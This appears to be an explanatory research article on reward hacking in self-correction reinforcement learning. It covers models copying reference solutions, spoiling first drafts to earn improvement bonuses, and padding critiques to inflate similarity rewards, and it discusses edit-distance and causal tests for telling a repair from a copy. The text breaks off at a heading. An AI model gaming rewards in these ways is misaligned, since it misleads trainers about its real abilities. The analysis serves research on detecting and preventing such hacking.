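# Reward hacking by copying a reference answer, and edit-distance filters for full rewrites in self-correction training

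## Self-correction training, reference solutions and shaped rewards

Self-correction training teaches a language model to correct its own wrong answers. The model writes a draft solution to a problem, then a revision, and the training program rewards it if the revision is correct. Many training problems come with a reference solution, a correct solution that a person or another model wrote beforehand. If the model can read the reference while it revises, or has memorised it, it can earn the reward by abandoning its own reasoning and copying the reference. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets a high score without having the ability that the score was supposed to measure.

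A trainer can try to screen out such revisions by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The trainer treats a revision very far from its draft as a full rewrite and discards or penalises it. No single paper appears to document both a model copying a visible reference during correction training and a trainer then filtering out large edits, so parts of this account are inferred from similar cases.

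### One draft and two correct revisions

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a model must find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. The model's draft writes n as 7k + 2 and correctly reduces the product to 4·6·8 = 192, but gives the remainder of 192 as 1 when it is 3 (192 = 27·7 + 3). The revision keeps the substitution and the product, replaces the 8 with 1 because the two have the same remainder, gets 24, and answers 3. This revision is a repair because it fixes the faulty step and keeps what was right.

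Suppose the training data also held a reference solution, invented here for illustration, that takes a different route. Modulo 7, the three factors are 4, −1 and 1, their product is −4, and −4 leaves remainder 3. A revision that abandons the draft and reproduces this solution also ends in 3. It is a reference copy because its content comes from the reference and not from the model's own reasoning. A checker that compares final answers marks both revisions correct, although only the repair gives any sign that the model found its mistake.

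### Policies, rollouts and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for how well each one went, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this applies to language models. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the prompt and the text so far. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. The reward usually arrives only at the end, as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

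The reward is a proxy for what the trainers want, and a model can earn it without doing what they want. The survey's example of reward hacking is a boat-racing game in which an agent earned reward for picking up items as well as for winning. The agent circled one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. In self-correction training, a correct revision is the proxy for skill at finding and fixing errors.

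Much current training of this kind uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain step by step. The training program samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and subtracts the group's mean reward from each score. The result is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

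Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and rollouts with a negative one less likely. Take eight rollouts of which two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. (GRPO usually also involves a "reference policy", a frozen model that keeps the trained one from drifting too far. It has nothing to do with reference solutions.)

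GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains. So if a repair and a copy are in the same group and both score 1, GRPO reinforces every token of each by the same amount.

When all rollouts in a group get the same score, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This is common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct rollout. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups, all right or all wrong, at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. These wasted groups are one reason trainers use reference solutions.

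### SCoRe and its progress bonus

SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2024) used Gemini models that are now several generations old, but it illustrates the problem clearly. In the first turn, the policy receives a problem and writes a draft. In the second, it receives the problem, its draft and a fixed instruction beginning "There might be an error in the solution above", and writes a revision. The instruction is the same whether the draft is right or wrong, so the policy has to determine whether anything needs fixing.

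SCoRe does not show the policy a reference solution. An automatic checker uses the known answer to score each attempt 1 or 0; for programming tasks, it runs test cases instead. SCoRe is therefore evidence about how rewards for correction behave, but it is not a case of copying from a visible reference.

Kumar and colleagues set out to fix a problem nearly opposite to wholesale rewriting. When they applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the second attempt, accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. They argue that two strategies do equally well on the training problems. The policy can learn to improve its drafts, or it can learn to write the best possible first draft and leave it unchanged. Only the first strategy is self-correction, and the reward does not favour it.

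They answered with two stages of training. Stage I rewards correct revisions while a penalty holds the drafts close to what the original model would have written, which loosens the tie between the two attempts. Stage II trains both attempts and adds a progress bonus to the reward for the revision:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here r₁ is the draft's reward, r₂ is the revision's, and α was 10 in the experiments. With rewards of 0 and 1, a revision that corrects a wrong draft earns 1 + 10 = 11, one that keeps a correct draft correct earns 1, and one that makes a correct draft wrong earns −10. Each attempt is credited only with its own immediate reward, so the bonus affects the revision's tokens and not the draft's.

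On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After SCoRe training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on drafts to 64.4% on revisions. Without the bonus, the gain shrank from 4.4 points to 2.6, so the bonus accounted for only part of the gain. Kumar and colleagues also measured the edit distance between drafts and revisions. They trained with REINFORCE, an older relative of GRPO that does not need the group comparison.

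A reward with extra terms of this kind is called a shaped reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues warn that each added term gives the policy something new to exploit, so a reward based only on correctness is harder to hack.

### A reward for each of four outcomes

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO and a more detailed scheme. The policy writes an answer, then a critique that ends in a verdict of true or false, and then a revision if the verdict was false. The first stage of reinforcement learning trains the answer and the critique. The second stage adds a reward term for the revision, which depends on whether the answer was right before and after it. The table shows this term beside SCoRe's formula and omits penalties for drift and rewards for correct formatting.

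| Draft, then revision | SCoRe: reward on the revision (α = 10) | Han and colleagues: revision term | Revision term plus final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 11 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Right, then right | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, then wrong | −10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| No revision, draft right | does not arise | 0 | 1 |
| No revision, draft wrong | does not arise | 0 | 0 |

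Han and colleagues describe the aim as rewarding successful correction, yet all four values they list are negative. In effect, the term is a penalty for revising that is smallest when the revision works. Their stated ordering also puts a harmful revision below a needless one, but the two values are equal. A successful correction still scores much higher than leaving a wrong answer in place, 0.9 against 0.

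A failed attempt, though, reduces the reward by 0.3. With these values, revising a draft that is certainly wrong has a positive expected reward only if the chance of success is above one in four. SCoRe's formula has no such threshold because it does not penalize a failed revision of a wrong draft.

The two schemes give the model different incentives about when to revise. Both calculate the reward only from whether the draft and the revision were correct, so how the model produced the revision has no effect. In the remainder problem, the repair and the copy would each receive 11 under SCoRe's formula and 0.9 under the other.

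### How a reference reaches the policy

Whether a policy can copy the reference answer depends on where the trainers put it. SCoRe, the reinforcement-learning stages of Han and colleagues, and the GRPO runs in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* use it only to compute the reward. The policy's prompt does not contain the answer, and the policy receives only a score for each rollout, so it cannot copy the reference.

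*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes a variant that gives the reference answer to the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward a rollout will earn and is discarded after training. Training reward rose faster with this extra input, but performance on held-out problems began to decline earlier, even though the policy itself never received the answer as input.

Other methods put the reference solution, or something made from it, into the model's context. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a hint generator condenses the reference solution into a procedural hint that omits the final answer. The hint is in the policy's prompt during training but not at deployment. One problem in the paper is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The reference solution rewrites 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide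 56, and the bases are 21 and 49, which sum to 70. A hint that conveys the rewriting step reveals most of the solution but not the final answer.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, go further and place the whole reference solution in the context of the model that proposes a correction, but they discard any proposal that contains the final answer. Outright copying is easiest in a setup like this because the text to copy is in the input.

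A reference can also influence the policy through a teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model (the student) answers from the problem alone. Another copy (the teacher) sees the reference solution and supplies a target probability for each next token of the student's answer. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) tested whether the student learns from the reference this way by giving the teacher the solution to a different problem. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.6%. Students scored 59.5% when the teacher had the correct reference and 67.6% when it had the wrong one. The wrong reference did not do better in every setting, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a policy learned from a reference just because one was in the context.

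The remaining way for a model to obtain a reference answer is to recall it from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of the wording of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test set. From the partial text alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's exact completions fell to zero.

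Wu and colleagues also found that training with random rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score but did not reliably improve its performance on newly generated arithmetic problems. They conclude that the training drew out solutions the model had already seen. A policy that has seen the solutions can copy a reference solution even when its prompt contains only the problem.

The memory in that study came from pre-training, the initial training on web text, but it can also come from later fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a 3-billion-parameter model whose average score on six benchmarks rose from 20.5% to 28.8% after fine-tuning on leaked test data, then to 31.7% after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning also made the leak harder to detect.

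It is less clear whether repeated reinforcement learning can create such a memory from the grader's scores alone. For MATH, Kumar and colleagues list 3,000 steps at a batch size of 512, or about 1.5 million samples from roughly 12,000 training problems, so each problem probably appeared about a hundred times. That could be enough for a policy to associate a problem with its final answer. It would not by itself teach the policy the wording of a reference solution, because the policy never receives that wording.

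### Why trainers want a repair

Trainers have a practical reason to prefer a repair to a copy, even when both end in the right answer. No reference solution is available at deployment, because users ask questions they don't have the answers to. A policy that has learned to copy a solution from its context can't use that skill once the solution is gone, and relying on memorized solutions doesn't help with a new problem either.

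The other reason is that a reward for the final answer scores a whole rollout as good or bad, without showing which steps were wrong. In the draft of the remainder problem, the substitution and the multiplication were correct, but a negative advantage would make them less likely along with the one bad step. Credit assignment, the task of working out which steps are to blame, gets harder as solutions get longer. Yang, Bai and colleagues found that in more than 60% of wrong rollouts from difficult mathematics problems, the first error came after the fiftieth step.

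A local correction supplies the missing information, because the lines that differ between the draft and the repaired solution show which step was wrong. Plain GRPO does not use this comparison on its own, since it assigns one advantage to the entire rollout, but a trainer or a finer-grained method could. A copied reference mostly does not provide this information. In the remainder problem, the copied lines differ from the draft almost everywhere, including where the draft was right.

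## Why copying the reference can earn more than repairing the error

Copying a reference solution can earn more reward than repairing a draft when three conditions hold. First, the reward depends only on whether the revision is correct, or on how closely it resembles the reference. Second, copying produces a rewarded revision more often than repairing does. Third, the training algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely. If one of these conditions fails, the incentive to copy weakens or disappears.

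No published study appears to report a policy copying a visible reference during correction training, so the reasons to expect it come from reward calculations and from experiments with similar setups.

### The expected reward of each strategy

Suppose a draft is wrong and the trainer uses SCoRe's progress bonus with α = 10, so a correct revision earns 11 and an incorrect one earns 0. Assume, purely for illustration, that attempts at repair succeed 30% of the time and that copying succeeds 98% of the time, with slips in transcription or formatting accounting for the rest. The expected rewards are:

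$$\text{repair: } 0.30 \times 11 = 3.3 \qquad\qquad \text{copy: } 0.98 \times 11 = 10.78$$

If the policy copies the reference in a share c of its revisions and attempts a repair in the rest, its expected reward is 3.3 + 7.48c, which rises with c. The bonus widens the gap between copying and repairing, but even with a plain reward of 1 for a correct revision, copying earns more than three times as much, with an expected reward of 0.98 compared with 0.30 for attempting a repair.

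The assumed 30% is probably too high for an untrained model. When the base model of Kumar and colleagues revised its answers to MATH problems, it changed the answer from wrong to right on 4.6% of them. Since 47.4% of its drafts were wrong, it fixed about one wrong draft in ten. It also changed the answer from right to wrong on 15.8% of problems, or three in ten of its correct drafts. The table applies SCoRe's formula to these rates and to two other strategies, keeping the assumed 98% for copying.

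| Strategy for the revision | Reward if the draft is wrong | Reward if the draft is right | Average over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise as the base model did | 1.07 | −2.30 | −0.71 |
| Leave the draft unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Copy the reference | 10.78 | 0.78 | 5.52 |

Copying the reference earns far more reward on wrong drafts and only slightly less on right ones. A policy that always copies doesn't have to judge whether its draft contains an error, although that judgement is a large part of self-correction.

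A penalty for failed revisions increases copying's advantage over repair. In the scheme of Han and colleagues, correcting a wrong draft earns 0.9 in total and a failed attempt loses 0.3. At a 30% success rate, a repair earns 0.06 on average and a copy earns 0.88. If repair succeeds only 10% of the time, its expected reward falls to about −0.18, so the policy does better to leave a wrong answer alone than to try to fix it, and copying is the only kind of revision still worth making.

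### When a correct answer is evidence of sound reasoning

A reward for the final answer can still favour sound reasoning if unsound reasoning rarely reaches the right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested this on two tasks. When models solved problems from MATH-500, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. When models judged which of two responses was better, correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, which is two for a judge but usually very large for a mathematics problem.

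A visible reference removes that protection because the policy no longer has to find the answer among many possible ones. The low rate of invalid reasoning in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will behave when it can read the solution.

Grading the reasoning steps as well as the answer would only partly help. A step checker could reject a revision that states the right answer without deriving it, but it would accept a full copy of the reference because the reference's steps are valid. The reward can discourage copying only if it depends on where the text came from or how the revision relates to the draft.

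### How often copying succeeds

Copying requires access to a solution. In SCoRe, the policy never sees the reference, so it could copy only a solution it had memorised. Copying also achieves less when the reference is a partial hint that stops well before the answer, and it is unreliable when the reference contains errors.

The assumed 98% is not far off when the prompt contains the whole solution. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained with full solutions as hints scored 95.2% on a multimodal mathematics benchmark when each question came with its correct solution.

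Models also tend to adopt an answer from their context before any training encourages it. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), Abbasloo and Cheng had models answer a question, read a challenger's argument against that answer, and answer again. When the first answer was right and the challenger's was wrong, untrained Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer only 53.3% of the time, and Gemma-2 9B 25.1%. In the reverse case, they ended on the right answer 84.1% and 93.2% of the time. Abbasloo and Cheng describe this behavior as close to unconditional surrender. A model that so readily switches to a challenger's wrong answer would probably also adopt a text labelled as the solution.

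The advantage of copying shrinks as the policy gets better at repair. If repairs succeeded 95% of the time, the gap under SCoRe's formula would be 0.33. The incentive to copy is therefore strongest on problems the policy can rarely solve, which are also the problems where trainers have most reason to supply a reference.

### What the training algorithm reinforces

GRPO gives successful copies and successful repairs in the same group the same advantage. In a large group of revisions of the same wrong draft, half of them copies and half attempts at repair, the success rates of 98% and 30% assumed above give a mean reward of 7.04. Before any division by the standard deviation, every correct revision therefore has an advantage of 3.96, and every incorrect one has an advantage of −7.04.

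Copies earn more on average because only one in fifty fails, compared with seven in ten attempted repairs. The average advantage is therefore 3.74 for a copy and −3.74 for an attempted repair. As copying becomes more common, the mean reward rises and the advantage of a repair falls. When nine in ten revisions are copies, the mean reward is 10.03, so a successful repair has an advantage of only 0.97 and a failed one has −10.03.

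When nearly every revision is a copy, about 85% of groups of eight are entirely correct, and the policy learns nothing from them. At that point, training barely increases copying, but it doesn't move the policy back towards repair either.

This process can begin only if the policy sometimes produces a copy. If one revision in a hundred is a copy, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one, which is enough for training to eventually reinforce copying. Trainers can also weaken the link between copying and reinforcement by changing the prompt. Phan and colleagues' own method samples some solutions with a hint in the prompt, but trains the policy to produce the successful ones from the problem alone. The policy can still memorise an answer this way, but it gets no reward for relying on a hint.

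Gaming a score does not always require training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised college application essays over five rounds, using scores and advice from a second instance of the same model. The judge's scores rose well above the ratings of human readers, which fell in the last round, even though the model's weights never changed. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Both models are old, and the task had no reference to copy, but the result makes it plausible that a policy with a solution in its prompt would start copying it at the first step of training.

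### Rewards for likeness to a reference

Some rewards measure how closely an output resembles a reference. If the policy can see the reference, an exact copy gets the highest possible score, and a repair that reaches the same answer by another route scores lower. A reward for correctness would give both the same score.

Trainers still have a reason to use such rewards, because a model can judge an output more reliably by comparing it with a reference than by judging it without one. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 labelled critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly when it assessed them directly, and 92% when it compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique.

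They then trained judge models with GRPO. A wrong verdict earned 0 and a correct verdict earned 1, plus a bonus if a separate model rated the judge's critique as similar enough to the human one. The judge was not given the human critique, so it could not copy it, but it still learned to inflate the similarity.

The first version of the measure was recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's critique. Recall did not penalise extra criticisms, and some of them would match the human's, so the model learned to list too many. Training reward rose while benchmark performance fell. Recall had been the most accurate measure in the test on 49 critiques, at 94%, but its accuracy on ordinary outputs did not prevent the policy from exploiting it once it was the training target.

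Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. In long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, the similarity reward rose and its verdicts got worse. Wang and colleagues don't explain exactly how repetition raised the score, but it may have done so by raising precision. Suppose the human made two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Recall is 0.5, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33. If the model repeats the matching point until it makes up nine of twelve points, and the comparison counts every repeat, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.6, which is above the 0.5 threshold for the bonus. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the comparing model to check for repetition.

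Both exploits involved padding, not copying a visible text. In their scheme, the similarity bonus also depends on a correct verdict, which limits how much a bad critique can earn. The equivalent condition in correction training would not prevent copying the reference, because the copy also has the right answer.

### Copying from passages in the prompt

The best-documented case of GRPO increasing copying comes from a different task. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that an automatic checker marked as supported by the passages. A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to pass. On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

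Pham and colleagues write the reward as

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

where ρ is the share of copied sentences, s_c is the share of copied sentences that pass the checker, and s_a is the same share for sentences the model wrote itself. This has the same form as the expected reward in the correction example. As long as copied sentences pass more often, the reward rises with every sentence the model copies instead of writing.

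The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it given only the question, because it adds nothing that needs evidence. Exact match measures whether the answer contains the expected facts.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length in words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
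| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drift from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO nearly maximised the reward while the answers got worse. The drift penalty kept copying at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as many questions and wrote shorter, emptier answers. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the model declined nearly two-thirds of the questions and had the lowest exact match of the four. This last result suggests that if training penalises a measurable sign of copying, the policy may shift to another easy way of earning the reward.

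Pham and colleagues also looked at which sentences GRPO reinforced. Among the sentences it either reinforced or discouraged, GRPO reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the "grounded" ones, meaning substantive, supported sentences that the model wrote itself. GRPO therefore did not single out copied sentences for reward. Copying could still earn more reward because sentences the model writes itself fail more often, as attempts at repair do in the example above.

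The remedy gives credit only to sentences that are supported, not copied and not vacuous. It also compares each sentence with all the others in the group, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from being in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, this reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences they wrote themselves by 46%.

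The comparison with self-correction is limited because the models had no draft to fix, and quoting a source is often a legitimate way to answer a question. But the study shows that GRPO nearly doubled the share of a policy's answers copied from its prompt when copied text was more likely to earn reward.

### Spoiled drafts and borrowed answers

A bonus for improvement also gives the policy an incentive to make its first draft worse so that there is something to correct. Suppose the trainer adds up the rewards for both attempts and reinforces the whole exchange with the total. Under SCoRe's formula, a right draft that stays right earns 2, and a wrong draft that becomes right earns 11. If repair succeeds one time in ten, spoiling a right draft earns about 1.1 on average, less than the 2 for leaving it alone. If the policy can copy a reference with 98% success, spoiling the draft earns 10.78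 on average. Access to a reference can therefore make spoiling a draft increase the expected reward when it otherwise would not.

SCoRe avoids much of this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. When Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B with their own implementation of SCoRe, its first answers were right 55.3% of the time across nine benchmarks, up from 53.3% before training, so there was no sign that the model had learned to spoil its first answers.

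Their own method, Self-Disagreement, does reinforce the whole exchange together. The policy answers, argues against its answer, judges whether that argument's answer is correct, and answers again. Abbasloo and Cheng say that spoiling the first answer is a real exploit that has appeared in their codebase, but they give no figures for it. First-answer accuracy did not fall in their reported runs, and the reward weights help explain why. A right first answer earns 1. A right final answer normally earns 1, but it earns 2 if both the first answer and the argument against it were wrong. A policy that spoils its first answer can therefore at best match the reward for getting both answers right.

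They also measured how often the final answer matched the challenger's. The rate was 0.693 when only the first answer earned a reward, and 0.705 in a version without the ruling. It fell to between 0.393 and 0.419 when the policy also earned a reward for ruling correctly on the challenge. The fall is large, although a match does not prove that the policy copied the challenger's answer.

The same remedy can't be expected to work against reference copying. The challenger in these experiments was the policy itself, which was right on only 39.5% of training items, so a policy that always sided with the challenger would often have ruled wrongly. But a reference solution is almost always right, so a policy that ruled "correct" every time and then copied would collect both the reward for the ruling and the reward for the answer.

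### What happens when the hint is gone

Phan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what a policy learns when it can always see the solution. With full hints, training reward rose quickly and outputs became extremely short, because the policy could read the answer in the hint and give it in a few tokens. This suggests that a policy can copy the answer without reproducing the whole reference. When revising, it could make a very small edit, keeping its faulty draft and changing only the last line.

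The policy trained with full hints scored 95.2% on the benchmark with the correct solution in the prompt and 33.6% without it. Phan and colleagues' own method, which uses hints sparingly, scored 93.8% and 38.4%. Any model does better when given the solution, so it is fairer to judge the harm of full hints by the scores without hints, where the policy trained with full hints scored 4.8 points lower. With the steps of the solution shuffled, the full-hint policy scored 20.4% and Phan and colleagues' policy scored 25.5%. Both policies lost about 13 points relative to their scores without hints, so they seem to have been about equally vulnerable to misleading hints, although Phan and colleagues take these results as evidence that their method resists them better.

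The damage was much greater in a simulation Phan and colleagues built to isolate the effect. Each artificial problem requires a series of decisions, and the policy can either work through them or guess directly among 100 possible answers. A full hint reveals the correct answer. Ordinary GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems without hints, while the policy trained with full hints scored 1%, the same as random guessing. Based on the starting probabilities they list, the untrained policy should have solved between a quarter and three-fifths of the easy problems, so training with full hints destroyed a skill the policy already had.

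Another version of the simulation generated responses with the full hint and then trained the policy to produce them without it. Accuracy on the hard training problems reached 71.2% because the policy had memorised answers, but it stayed at 1% on new hard problems.

Their main method is the closest to correction training with a visible reference. After a failed attempt, the policy receives the problem, its own wrong solution, the score and the opening part of the reference, and writes a new solution. The method reveals more of the reference after an epoch in which every unaided attempt at the problem fails, and less if any succeeds. It keeps a guided solution only if that solution scores higher than every unaided one.

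One of their examples shows that a policy can use a partial reference without copying it. The problem asks how many sets of planets a colony can occupy with exactly 12 units, given five planets that take 2 units each and six that take 1 unit each. The draft set up the right equation but answered 110, because it included 10 sets with eight 1-unit planets when there are only six. The partial reference was only a hint to think about combinations and constraints, and it broke off mid-sentence. In its new solution, the policy kept the equation, limited the 1-unit planets to six and reached the correct answer of 100.

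Training with references in this way also improved the model's performance when it had no reference. On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% after training with the method, against 19.7% after ordinary GRPO. Phan and colleagues warn that the shortcut could return if the revealed part of the solution gives away too much of the answer.

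## What distinguishes a repair from a full rewrite and from a copy

In the planets problem, the policy kept its own equation and used a hint from the reference to fix the count. It could also have discarded the draft and solved the problem from scratch, or kept every line and changed only the last number to match the reference. To tell these revisions apart, a trainer has to check separately how much of the draft survives and where the new content came from.

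A full rewrite keeps little or nothing of the draft, and a reference copy takes its new content from the reference. A response can be both. A repair is neither, because it keeps what was sound in the draft and the policy works out the correction itself. The table shows the four combinations for the remainder problem, where the draft reached 4·6·8 = 192 but then gave the remainder as 1 instead of 3.

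| | New content from the policy's reasoning | New content from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the draft survives | Repair: keeps the product, replaces the 8 with 1, gets 24 and answers 3 | Patched copy: keeps every line, including the wrong remainder, and changes the final answer to 3 |
| Little of the draft survives | Fresh solution: expands the product to n³ + 12n² + 44n + 48, reduces the coefficients modulo 7, gets 38 at n = 2 and answers 3 | Full copy: reproduces the reference's factors 4, −1 and 1, their product −4, and the answer 3 |

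Edit distance measures how much a model changed its first attempt, but a trainer worried about copying wants to know whether the model copied the reference answer. A filter that rejects large edits removes fresh solutions along with full copies, and it accepts small fixes copied from the reference along with the model's own repairs.

Small edits that borrow content from other solutions are easy to produce. *Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger, 2016) describes Clara, a tool that corrects students' programs with expressions from other students' correct solutions. Clara renames the variables in those expressions to fit the program being corrected and chooses the combination that changes the program least. One student's program for differentiating a polynomial was right except that it returned 0.0 where the assignment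 required the list [0.0]. Clara changed only that value, about 3% of the program.

Clara can also fall back on what Gulwani and colleagues call the trivial repair, which deletes all the student's variables and replaces them with those of a correct solution. Because this is nearly always possible, Clara's 97% success rate meant little on its own, so Gulwani and colleagues also measured how much of each program the repairs changed. In 68% of cases the change was less than 0.3 of the program's size. Borrowing from a correct solution is harmless here because the student only has to learn from the correction, whereas in self-correction training the policy has to learn to produce it.

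### How much of the draft survives

For programs, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives an exact definition of the smallest repair. Take a faulty program C and a set E of edits to its lines. A minimal correction is

$$\arg\min_E |E| \quad \text{subject to } C \text{ with edits } E \text{ passing every test}$$

Edit precision is roughly the share of a model's edits that were needed. If one line is wrong and the model changes that line and nine others, its precision is 10%. Tests alone don't measure this. When prompted to make minimal edits, GPT-5.1-Codex produced programs that passed the tests in 76.1% of cases, but its precision was 39.7%.

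Most of this over-editing falls short of a full rewrite. A manual check of patches that passed the tests but changed too much found that 66.8% altered blocks of code that were already correct, and only 7.8% regenerated the whole solution. *PAFT* (2026) describes a bug that required changing only one token. The model instead reformulated the condition, moved a statement and altered a comment, and the result failed the tests. Because such a revision is neither a clean repair nor a full rewrite, where to draw the line between the two is partly a matter of choice.

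The definition is harder to apply to written mathematics, where no test suite can check a half-edited argument. A mistake can also have more than one good repair, and a repair doesn't have to match the reference. In the remainder problem, the policy could replace the 8 with 1 before multiplying, or keep 192 and redo the division.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the draft had been based on a misreading of the problem, with n written as 7k + 3. The factors would be 5, 7 and 9, their product 315 and the remainder 0. A policy that finds and fixes the misreading has to change every number after it. The revision is a repair, but its text is close to a full rewrite because the draft had almost nothing sound to keep. It is therefore fairer to measure the share of the draft's sound material that survives than the share of all its text. Such cases may be uncommon in long solutions,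 because the first error usually came late in the rollouts that Yang, Bai and colleagues studied.

A paraphrase raises the opposite difficulty. The policy might turn the draft's equations into sentences, keep the factors 4, 6 and 8 and the product 192, and correct only the division. This changes almost every line but keeps every idea. For code, Gulwani and colleagues count two programs as matching if their loops have the same structure and their variables can be paired so that each pair takes the same values in the same order on a set of test inputs. Among correct solutions to the polynomial assignment, they found 15 ways of writing the expression for one variable that were equivalent in this sense. The nearest counterpart in mathematics is to compare intermediate results, and by that measure the paraphrase is a repair.

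Even a careful reader cannot always tell whether a repair kept the student's idea. Gulwani and colleagues inspected 100 of Clara's repairs and judged 81 to be good. Another 11 were correct but did not follow the student's idea, and in the remaining 8 they could not work out what the student's idea was.

The patched copy is hard to recognise for a different reason. The example in the table is visibly inconsistent, because it still gives the remainder of 192 as 1 and then answers 3. A slightly more thorough policy would change both numbers, and its revision would then be identical to that of a policy that had redone the division. The text gives the least evidence of its source when the edits are very small. In a borderline case, a policy reads the answer 3 in the reference, sees that its draft disagrees and then finds the faulty division itself. The policy makes the correction itself but relies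 on the reference to detect the error, and a policy trained this way may never learn to detect errors without one.

A policy can work independently and still produce a solution very like the reference, because many problems have one natural method. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured how often small code models wrote nearly the same program twice in a row. When the prompt contained only the task, between 2% and 14% of retries were near-identical to the previous attempt. Both attempts came from the same model, so these figures do not measure how often a model would match someone else's solution. They do show that a model can write closely similar programs with nothing to copy from, at least for short functions.

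### A causal definition of repair

Since the finished text cannot settle these cases, it helps to define repair by what would have happened otherwise. A repair responds to the draft: had the draft contained a different error, the policy would have made a different correction. A full copy of the reference would have come out the same whatever the draft contained. Write x for the problem, s for the reference if the policy can see it, d for the draft and d′ for an altered draft. A revision can be a repair only if

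$$P(\text{correction} \mid x, s, d) \neq P(\text{correction} \mid x, s, d')$$

The comparison is between probabilities because a policy that samples its output can revise the same draft in different ways.

The condition has to apply to the correction, not the whole revision, because a patched copy repeats the draft's text and so also changes with the draft. Suppose someone alters the draft so that it gives 4·6·8 = 182, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 7. A policy that repairs will fix the multiplication, while one that patches will leave 182 in place and write 3 at the end.

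Researchers already use interventions of this kind to test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and reruns the model from that point. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserts altered steps and lets the model finish the draft. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) alters the draft's conclusion and checks whether the final answer follows it.

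A trainer can also swap drafts between models. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) did this with 240 cases and models from four families. The source of the draft made no difference that remained significant after statistical correction, but changing the model that revised it moved the success rate on initially failed drafts by 45 to 77 percentage points.

### Removing the draft

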